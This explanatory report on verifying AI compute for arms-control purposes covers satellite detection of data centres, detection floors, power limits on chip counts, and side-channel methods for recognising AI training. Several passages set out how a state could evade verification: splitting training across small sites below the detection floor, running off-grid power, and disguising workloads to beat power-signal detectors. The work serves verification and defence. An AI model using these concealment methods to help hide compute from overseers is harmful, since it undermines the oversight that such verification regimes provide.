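Satellite images can sometimes show which building holds missing chips, whereas a production balance can only suggest that chips are missing. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that gets rid of the heat usually stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it without the owner's permission. Governments have long used national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, to inspect other states without their cooperation. Commercial satellites now let private researchers do some of the same work.

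### From a county to a cooling tower

Epoch AI runs the largest public search. It started with the 13 American sites in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and *Data Centers* now lists 99 sites in several countries. The analysts get their first leads from company announcements, local news, commercial databases and social media, which often give only a city or county. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI looked through images of the area and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre the group had already identified in Indiana.

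Without a lead, an analyst has to choose search areas by geography. New sites tend to cluster near major power lines and fibre routes, and in China the eight official hubs are an obvious place to start.

The next step is to look for construction, which is easier to see than a finished site because it changes so much land at once. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show cleared ground and new buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the usual order of work: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling and electrical equipment. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a verifier has many chances to photograph a large one before it opens.

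Construction images can also contradict an owner's claims. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were still unfinished. The same check would help at Ulanqab, where the finished buildings may support far less than the planned 2 gigawatts.

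A finished data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Loading bays full of lorries suggest a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for three features that together suggest a data centre:

- cooling units, which are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a neat row beside the building
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid

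Analysts can identify most of this equipment in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but they need pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller to count the fans on each cooling unit. Substations are usually open yards in the United States but are often indoors in China and the United Arab Emirates.

Finally, the analyst compares the images with permits and news reports. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number and power of the generators, the number of buildings and the owner. The analyst can check the plans in the permits against the construction visible in the images and correct errors in either source. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35.

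### Estimating size from the cooling equipment

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

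One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

Few sites allow such a close check. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it tuned the model using some of the same reference data. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

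To estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its power, an analyst has to know which type of chip it holds. Epoch AI usually infers this from the owner and the opening date. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025 holds NVIDIA B200s. This inference relies on estimates of which companies own which chips, and no such estimates exist for military sites.

How much computing capacity a given amount of power supports depends on the chip. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 MW of IT power supports about 118,000 H100e at xAI's Colossus 2 but only 79,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses Amazon's own chips. If the power estimate could also be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, a site that appears to draw 100 MW might hold from 56,000 to 166,000 H100e. An analyst could be confident that such a site was far above the threshold of several thousand chips, but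 could not use the estimate to check a declared chip count to within a few per cent.

### Military bases and countries without public permits

The table shows which steps would still work in two harder settings. The entries are inferences from what each step requires.

| Step | Country without public permits | Military base |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Power lines, fibre routes and official hubs; perhaps local news | Many bases are already known, but there are few other leads |
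| Watching construction | Works | Works, though bases put up many unexplained buildings |
| Finding cooling equipment | Works | Works |
| Finding generators and substations | Works, if they are outdoors | Weaker, because the rest of the base needs them too |
| Checking permits and company statements | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Flying a drone or aircraft over the site | Needs the state's consent | Consent very unlikely |
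| Estimating size from cooling | Works, with fewer ways to catch a mistake | Same, and the chip type is unknown |

On a military base, most of the evidence comes from construction and cooling. Secrecy about a building's purpose is normal there, so a refusal to explain it reveals little. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, because this could make verification much harder.

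An underground site might show no recognisable cooling equipment. Instruments placed nearby might still detect noise, electromagnetic emissions, or vibration from compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these instruments as a way to confirm a suspected site rather than find one, since somebody has to know where to put them. Intercepting communications is also of limited use, because a training run's heavy traffic stays on the site's internal network.

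### The detection floor

Every search method has a detection floor, the facility size below which it cannot reliably find a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate this floor from the cooling equipment that sites of different sizes need and how common that equipment is on other buildings. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent (H100e).

| Size (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears | If nobody is hiding the site |
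|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Other heavy industry | Detectable |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Tower arrays or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units | No distinctive exterior |

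The case for 10 MW depends on the cooling equipment being unusually large for the building. Computers drawing 10 MW fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. But the cooling towers or large chiller plants that serve them are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, and outside data centres they mostly serve big buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is unusual.

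Cooling towers are not unique to data centres, however. If 3% of the smaller buildings in a region had them, a region with a million such buildings would have 30,000 with towers. An analyst also has to check the size and position of the towers. At a 10 MW data centre they stand in tall arrays on the ground, while some ordinary buildings have smaller units on the roof.

This clue disappears at 1 MW. Manufacturers' designs for data centres of that size use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. Equipment of this type serves 19% of American commercial floor space. A site with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites and can take them from an angle, but these pictures also show only the outside.

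The experimental evidence for the 10 MW floor comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and at least one was a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW were in the sample, so it is hard to know how reliable the perfect score is. If there were ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If there were 30, the lower limit would be about 90%."At least 95%" could be established only with 59 or more sites and no misses.

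The sample also has a gap between 3.2 and 10 MW, where a verifier most needs an answer. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, at 1.3 kW each, draws 6.5 MW. Cooling towers start to make economic sense at around that size, so the site may or may not have them.

Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report how often the classifier mistook ordinary buildings for data centres. For a national search, this matters as much as the detection rate. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings would give human analysts 10,000 false leads.

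Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e figure rests on this single piece of open research. They think it proves that detection is possible at that size, but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Deliberate concealment would raise the minimum detectable size by an unknown amount. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they would not rule it out with full confidence.

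The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about searching from scratch. It considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that even these may look too generic to identify if the analyst doesn't already know where they are. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Clymer's result is largely compatible with this, because a classifier only has to label the images it is given, while a national search also requires recent, cloud-free, high-resolution images of every plausible building. Each image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

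Even if the detection floor stayed at 10 MW, a site below it could hold more computing power each year as chips become more efficient. Ten megawatts can run about 7,700 H100s at 1.3 kW each, or the equivalent of about 11,800 H100s at the efficiency of Colossus 2. Training methods are improving too, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. A treaty that kept restricting the same level of AI capability would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller sites.

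### How much of the world's compute has an address

Epoch AI had matched 15% of world compute to buildings as of November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later, the group put the share at 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. If the world total were 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), as Koopmanschap and Barten assumed, a 45% share would leave about 11 million without a known location. A military cluster of 100,000 H100e would be less than 1% of that unlocated compute.

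Most of the 11 million is probably in ordinary commercial buildings that nobody has catalogued yet. Epoch AI started with the United States and the largest sites, and it mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. The five largest sites on its list together hold about 4.9 million H100e. Finding sites of that size can raise the located share quickly without making small or secret ones easier to find.

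Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss sites that no news report, rumour or database mentions. Its other blind spots include the many data centres below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute, and the many places where local governments don't publish permits.

Amazon's standard data centre lacks the most useful visual clue, obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. It is an exception to the argument from cooling towers, because a building with that many chips would normally draw well over 10 MW. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as newer chips produce more heat in the same space. Until then, a verifier who searched only for visible cooling could miss large sites whose owners had not tried to hide them.

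Even an excellent estimate of a site's size may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips and 237 MW of IT power, but labels the named user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret, so a government that rents chips from one of them could run a secret project at a publicly listed site.

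### Whether to track buildings or chips

Those who favour searching for buildings argue that a project capable of matching the leading developers would be too big to hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) accepts this for the largest data centres because they use so much power and land. At 1,246 MW, Colossus 2 is over a hundred times the size of the 10 MW site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable.

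Scher and Thiergart, who favour tracking chips, agree that 100,000 H100s in one place would probably be detectable. But in their example a state splits them among 20 linked data centres, each needing at most about 6.5 MW for its servers. They assume for illustration that splitting the work would add 30% to the cost, which they think a government determined to break a treaty could easily afford. They would still monitor buildings as well as chips.

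The two positions rest on different assumptions about how well distributed training works, in which separate groups of chips train one model and exchange results over long distances. If it works poorly, a state that wants a leading model has to build a site large enough for satellites to find, and small sites matter much less. But if it works well, 20 sites too small for satellites to detect are nearly as dangerous as one detectable site.

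Companies already train across more than one building. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, though these were connected by a fast private network. Rahman studied much slower connections and concluded that large training runs are still feasible, although they tend to lose more efficiency as the number of sites grows. This conclusion goes well beyond the experiments, since the largest published run of the type he modelled used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the 10^26 that the example company in the first section declared for a year. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain at the largest scales.

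Splitting a project also gives a verifier more sites to find. If each of 20 sites independently had a 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 64%. At 1% each, it would be 18%. The chances may not be independent, since sites built to one design would share its strengths and weaknesses. Finding one site might then lead to others, as it did when Epoch AI recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. But an isolated cluster of 5,000 chips could have many innocent uses, and Rahman warns that a regulator might be unable to prove it was part of a larger project.

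Rahman notes that the inefficiency of distributed training makes chip tracking more effective, because a scattered project needs more hardware for the same result. If the extra 30% in Scher and Thiergart's example all went on chips, the state would need 130,000 instead of 100,000. There would be a good chance of detecting that many missing chips with a registry that followed every chip from the factory. The public estimates in the previous section are too imprecise for this, since their combined range for chips inside China spans about 1.3 million H100e.

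The choice between tracking chips and using satellite images depends on access as well as technology. If inspectors can enter the chip factories, tracking chips is the stronger method, and it also covers small sites. Without inspectors, a foreign verifier can still use satellite images, which reveal a large site more reliably than a scattered one. If the state also makes its own chips, the verifier has only images and informants.

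Specialists disagree about how these considerations balance. The team behind AI 2040, a scenario about the future of AI, modelled covert projects. *Additional Research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions and remained substantially uncertain.

### What may be inside the building

Cooling towers, generators and a substation show that a building uses a lot of electricity, probably for computers, but not that the computers contain AI chips. Ordinary cloud services need similar equipment, and so do cryptocurrency mines, whose machines are often built only for mining and cannot train AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten cite official figures that list 137 mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

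Thermal images have the same limitation. In December 2025 the British satellite company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with each pixel covering 3.5 metres. According to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the company said the image showed which rooftop chillers and transformers were active. That could help a verifier distinguish a working site from an empty or half-filled one, but the heat at Rockdale came from bitcoin mining.

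Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to learn the number and type of chips, or even the power they use, from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replies that the images can still confirm construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. It adds that pictures taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of racks will stand. But a row of racks could hold AI chips, ordinary processors or disks.

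The chips in a data centre can also change while the building stays the same. Epoch AI projects that between September 2026 and the third quarter of 2028, the Omaha site's IT power will grow by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 MW, while its computing capacity will grow to about four and a half times its starting level, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e. Most of the increase in computing capacity would come from newer chips. A satellite could photograph the added cooling equipment, but not the replacement of old chips with faster ones inside an existing hall.

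## What electricity use shows about the amount and kind of computing

A satellite image can show that a building probably holds computers, but not how many AI chips are in it. The electricity supply sets a ceiling on that number, whatever the owner declares. If a verifier can also measure how the load changes from moment to moment, the pattern may help show what the chips are doing.

### From megawatts to chips

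The ceiling comes from dividing the power available by the power each chip needs:

maximum chips = site power ÷ (facility overhead × power per chip)

Facility overhead is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. An overhead of 1.1 means cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 10% to the computers' power use. Power per chip includes the chip's share of its server's power.

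The table compares two generations of NVIDIA chip at a hypothetical site that can draw 50 MW, with illustrative overheads of 1.1 for an efficient building and 1.5 for an inefficient one. An H100 needs about 1.3 kW. A Blackwell GPU in a 72-GPU rack needs about 1.67 kW and does as much computing as 2.5 H100s.

| Chip | Overhead | Power for computers | Maximum chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.1 | 45.5 MW | 35,000 | 35,000 |
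| H100 | 1.5 | 33.3 MW | 25,600 | 25,600 |
| Blackwell | 1.1 | 45.5 MW | 27,300 | 68,200 |
| Blackwell | 1.5 | 33.3 MW | 20,000 | 50,000 |

The Blackwell site holds fewer chips but has about twice the computing power. The highest estimate in H100e is 2.7 times the lowest. The estimates in the Blackwell rows are probably somewhat high, because the rack's rating leaves out storage and the network between racks. At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, the same site would hold 39,000 to 54,000 H100e.

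Any of these estimates would disprove a claim that the site had only enough power for a few hundred chips, but they are much less useful for checking a plausible declaration. If the owner declared 20,000 H100s, the site would have enough power for another 5,600 at the higher overhead or 15,000 at the lower one. Either surplus could power an undeclared cluster of 5,000.

The estimate also goes out of date as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart use a growth rate of about 1.6 times a year for chips' performance per watt, which is faster than Pilz and colleagues found for whole systems. At that rate, an analyst who still assumed the original chips after three years would underestimate the amount of computing by a factor of 4.1.

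The 50 MW figure may be wrong. A grid connection limits how much power the site can draw, but a half-empty building draws much less. Owners also often install spare transformers and generators so that the site can keep running when one fails. Thirty generators of 2.5 MW each add up to 75 MW, even if the building never needs more than 50 MW. The power ceiling is therefore more reliable as an upper limit on the computing hardware at the site than as an estimate of how much is installed.

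### When there is no electricity bill

For a commercial site, the utility's bill would show how much of the available power the owner used. A site drawing 50 MW all year would consume 438 gigawatt-hours. A bill for half that amount would mean that not every chip ran at full capacity all year.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that searching for data centres through electricity records requires the utility's cooperation. Most electricity customers in China buy from central government-owned grid companies, so the records would come from the government under suspicion.

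On a military base, electricity records may be accurate but too coarse to isolate computing, because one meter at the boundary could cover housing, workshops, radar and a data centre. Suppose the base normally uses 40 MW and its demand varies by 10 MW between summer and winter. A new 50 MW data centre would be obvious in the total, but the 6.5 MW drawn by a cluster of 5,000 H100s might be mistaken for the effect of a cold winter. A base that generates its own power may have no electricity bill.

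Physical evidence can replace some of the missing records:

| Evidence | What it helps estimate | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines and substations | The most power the grid can supply | Spare equipment; other users on the same line |
| Generators | The most power the site can make | Many are backups that seldom run |
| Fuel deliveries | Electricity generated over a period | Gas may arrive by pipe; a base burns fuel for other purposes |
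| Heat | Whether the site is running, and roughly how hard | Weather, other machinery and heat released into water |

Fuel deliveries are most revealing at a large site. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so 50 MW of continuous power takes about 324,000 litres a day, which would fill nine or ten 35,000-litre road tankers. The 6.5 MW cluster would need about 42,000 litres a day, a little more than one tanker, and that might go unnoticed at a base that already receives fuel for vehicles and aircraft.

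Generating power on site also produces more heat there. A gas turbine that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 93 MW of waste heat while supplying 50 MW to the data centre. The data centre turns that 50 MW into heat too, so the site releases 143 MW in total. An owner who disconnects from the grid removes one kind of evidence but releases nearly three times as much heat in the same area.

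A nuclear reactor could power a cluster off the grid without regular fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart compare the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need with the output of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, which can provide up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A state that can build such reactors could therefore, in principle, run a very large cluster without the grid. But few states can build them, and a ship can cool its reactor with seawater. A reactor on land that turned a third of its heat into electricity would have to get rid of about 260 MW of waste heat while supplying 130 MW. The comparison is not evidence that anyone has built such a power supply for AI.

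The US military wants small reactors for its bases. The Pentagon designed Project Pele, its transportable reactor, to supply 1 to 5 MW, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. Five megawatts would power about 3,800 H100s, not counting cooling. A 50 MW site would need at least ten reactors of that size, but one would be enough for a cluster near the threshold of several thousand chips.

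Off-grid supply is therefore most plausible for small clusters, which satellites are also least likely to find. A few engines or a gas pipe would be enough to supply one, and a base might already have both.

### How much computing the energy paid for

Even with a perfect meter, a verifier would find it difficult to convert electricity use into an amount of computing, because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the work it is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on individual NVIDIA A100s, using the chips' built-in energy counters.

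The operation that used the most energy in the tests was 32-bit arithmetic on numbers that made many of the chip's transistors switch, at 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The one that used the least, 8-bit arithmetic on zeros, took 0.786 picojoules, about a 25th as much. Precision made the largest difference, but even at a fixed precision, changing the numbers nearly doubled the energy.

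A verifier who wants to avoid false accusations has to accept any total that honest work could have produced at its most expensive. If the declared work was really cheap, the energy left over could have paid for something else. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount of hidden work that the energy total allows as:

hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

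The overhead here is the power the chip draws when it is not computing. For one A100, this ranged from 63 watts when cold to 96 watts just after heavy work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues combined the two limits and found that the worst case occurred when the declared 16-bit work filled 42% of the chip's capacity. The meter could not then rule out hidden 8-bit work equal to 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so in the remaining 58% of the time it could do 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

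The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value least helpful to the verifier at the same time. In an experiment on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues ran undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while keeping the energy total within the honest range. Under their assumptions, the true worst case for the A100 should therefore lie between 0.41 and 1.16.

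Kimpson and colleagues could not control the chips' clock speed. They also have no version of the formula for a whole site, where the owner can divide work among the chips in many ways, so they do not claim that 0.41 applies to every chip at a site. If it did, the meter at a 10,000-chip site could miss the work of 4,100 chips. A real meter on the supply cable would add its own errors, including from cooling and power conversion.

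A verifier can narrow the range with more information about the declared work. Rerunning that work on its own chips lowers the upper bound from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the owner ran it. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method ready to provide the clock speed, and without it the bound stays near 1. Their lowest figure, 0.059, would still be the work of 590 chips in 10,000, and it also depends on assuming that the hidden work resembles two language-model calculations they measured and that the chip never sits cold.

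### Is the load from computing?

A busy data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. Utility records can reveal this difference, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously have loads similar to a data centre's. The American mining sites that Koopmanschap and Barten count have an average capacity of 75 MW, so a steady 50 MW load could easily be a mine.

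The number of possible sites grows quickly as the load gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The estimate probably misses some company and Chinese sites. A load of 0.1 MW is also ordinary for medium-sized commercial customers, of which there are millions. Electricity records are therefore better for checking a building already under suspicion than for finding suspicious buildings. If the building also has the right cooling equipment, there is a fairly strong case that it is used for computing, but not that the computing is for AI.

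### Is the computing AI training?

Power use during training looks steady over an hour but rises and falls about once a second. In each step, the chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, with a drop of about 30% in published measurements of large systems. An electricity bill cannot show these swings because even an hourly reading averages thousands of steps.

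In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a faster meter on a site's power supply could detect AI training. They simulated sites where one large job, either training or inference, used nine-tenths of the computers' peak power and several small training jobs shared the rest. The meter took 20 readings a second for five minutes.

The rhythm is hard to follow because it drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so one overheating chip or congested cable can change the length of each step. Kimpson and colleagues tracked the rhythm with a method from sonar. They divided the five minutes into overlapping 16-second pieces, calculated how strongly the power varied at each frequency in each piece, and searched for the strongest signal whose frequency changed gradually from one piece to the next.

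With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of inference cases, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler method that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but 23% with moderate drift. The tracking method worked with as few as two readings a second, but its detection rate fell to 32% when the meter averaged each reading over a full second.

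With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, a site with no large training run would cause about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Combining the evidence from the whole day makes the method more practical. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, a combined test raised three false alarms.

These results are promising, but they come entirely from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based the training signal on published measurements, but they designed the inference signal themselves and have not checked it against a real site. The method also detects any regular cycle, which could come from a repeated non-AI calculation, a large batch of inference or the hardware's own power controls. Small training jobs that a site is permitted to run could trigger an alarm too. This would be a serious problem at a shared centre in China's national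 network, where many customers may be training models legitimately.

Measurements closer to the chips give clearer results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their program first classified each recording as AI or non-AI, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was 97% accurate on models absent from its training data.

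The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the chip's power draw when the program updated the model's parameters, a step that depends mostly on memory speed. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that the sensor did not need to be very fast. They took 10 million readings a second, but keeping only one in 256 hardly affected the results.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on a single H200. Kimpson recorded the GPU's current while it read prompts, generated answers and sat idle, which were the activities its owner would declare. A program then flagged any current that looked different from these reference recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even though the reference recordings contained none.

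The program raised one false alarm in about 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. The program raised no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour. All the AI work used one model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a leading general-purpose model.

An alarm from Kimpson's program means that the work was undeclared, but the work may not be training. Ordinary non-AI calculations kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. Innocent omissions from the reference can also trigger it. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for almost all the time the chip was idle. A laboratory with hundreds of legitimate programs would need to record each one repeatedly over several days, because the signals change slightly.

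Kimpson also reports that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU using the chips' own power and activity readings. This is the broadest test of hardware so far. But the readings pass through software that the owner controls, so a government could falsify them. Operators can also lower the detection rate of some of these methods by disguising their workloads, though this usually slows the work or requires extra computing.

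None of these researchers took measurements from outside a site's boundary. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson needed physical access to the server's cables, and a verifier would need the host's permission to install a site meter like the simulated one. A foreign verifier without access may be able to tell that a building is probably full of computers, but the published research gives no way to tell from a distance whether they are training AI.

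### Is the model an agent or a narrow tool?

A government could admit to training AI but claim that the model is a narrow tool for reading radar images when it is an autonomous agent, which carries out long tasks with little supervision. None of these power studies tried to distinguish these two kinds of training, and no known power signal measured from outside a site can do so.

Training the agent and training the radar tool involve the same basic cycle of processing examples and updating the model's settings, but with different examples and different measures of success. Gargiulo and Kulp's program could recognise training on unfamiliar models because this cycle looks similar across models. That similarity is likely to make a model's purpose harder to infer.

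Kimpson's experiments show that the power signal gives little information about the result of training. In one run he carried out all the steps of training but discarded every update, so the model did not change. His program flagged every period of that run, just as it did with real training.

Developers often train agents by letting a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the successful attempts. This alternates long periods of inference with short periods of training, which might produce a recognisable pattern in electricity use. Even if somebody learned to detect this pattern reliably, it would be weak evidence that a developer is training an agent. Developers use the same technique for narrow tools, such as programs that play a single game, and they can also train an agent to imitate recorded examples, which involves no such alternation.

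The total amount of computing is more informative. If the 50 MW site had 50,000 H100e running at 40% of peak speed, it would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A government that had declared only a radar tool would have to explain why it used so much computing, although the electricity total alone would not disprove a claim that it had also trained a large scientific model.

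A small total would not rule out an agent either, because a developer can train an existing general-purpose model further to use software or pursue long tasks. This takes much less computing than building the original model, and it might look like permitted work on a narrow tool.

Sensors placed beside the chips could eventually reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered a model's structure from power or electromagnetic signals, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided its work internally. A model's structure reveals little about its purpose, because the same design can be used to read radar images or operate a computer. Recovered text would reveal much more about what a model was doing, but it could also expose military secrets, so the host would have good reason to refuse the sensors.

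## Declarations, inspections and human sources

The sensors that can recognise AI training must be inside the data centre, so a verifier can use them only if the owner agrees. A government can legally require a company to agree, but most of today's AI rules don't cover the government's own computers.

### What current rules cover

The European Union's AI Act (2024) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The Act still covers systems with both military and civilian users. It requires a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to notify the European Commission if training took more than 10^25 operations, but a defence ministry that trained the same model for its own use would not have to.

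American state laws focus on private developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that doesn't fit an intelligence agency. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on large companies. Neither state could go much further, because a state cannot regulate a federal agency unless Congress consents.

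On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. None of these steps involves counting chips or accounting for chip-hours. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor. Amazon, which runs much of the intelligence agencies' classified computing, did not sign.

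The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI, but neither has announced an agreement on verification. Both governments' statements after their September summit, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

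An incident channel depends on each side reporting on itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. A secret military project could easily fall outside such a system. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can accommodate.

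Bessent said the two leaders agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Reconciling commercial records could not verify compliance, because a commander's approval of an operation uses no measurable amount of computing.

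### What a state would have to provide

For reconciliation to work on state-owned compute, the state would have to supply the records that a company's suppliers, customers and auditors normally keep. It would also have to let the verifier test them.

| What the state provides | What it adds to the sum | How a verifier could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory with serial numbers | Chips acquired and retired | Compare it with foreign suppliers' sales; ask to see a random sample of chips |
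| List of sites | Where the chips are | Satellite images and visits |
| Declared workload, with logs | Chip-hours of declared work | Rerun a sample of the work |
| Meters or network monitors | Idle time and undeclared work | Check seals; look for cables that bypass the devices |

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring what hardware an organisation owns and declaring what it does with it. Declarations of use are far more sensitive because they would include a model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces), its data and its code. They think states could accept ownership declarations more readily, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. For use declarations, they suggest computers, checked by both sides, that would take in the secret material and release only a small amount of information, such as whether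 the work complied with a rule.

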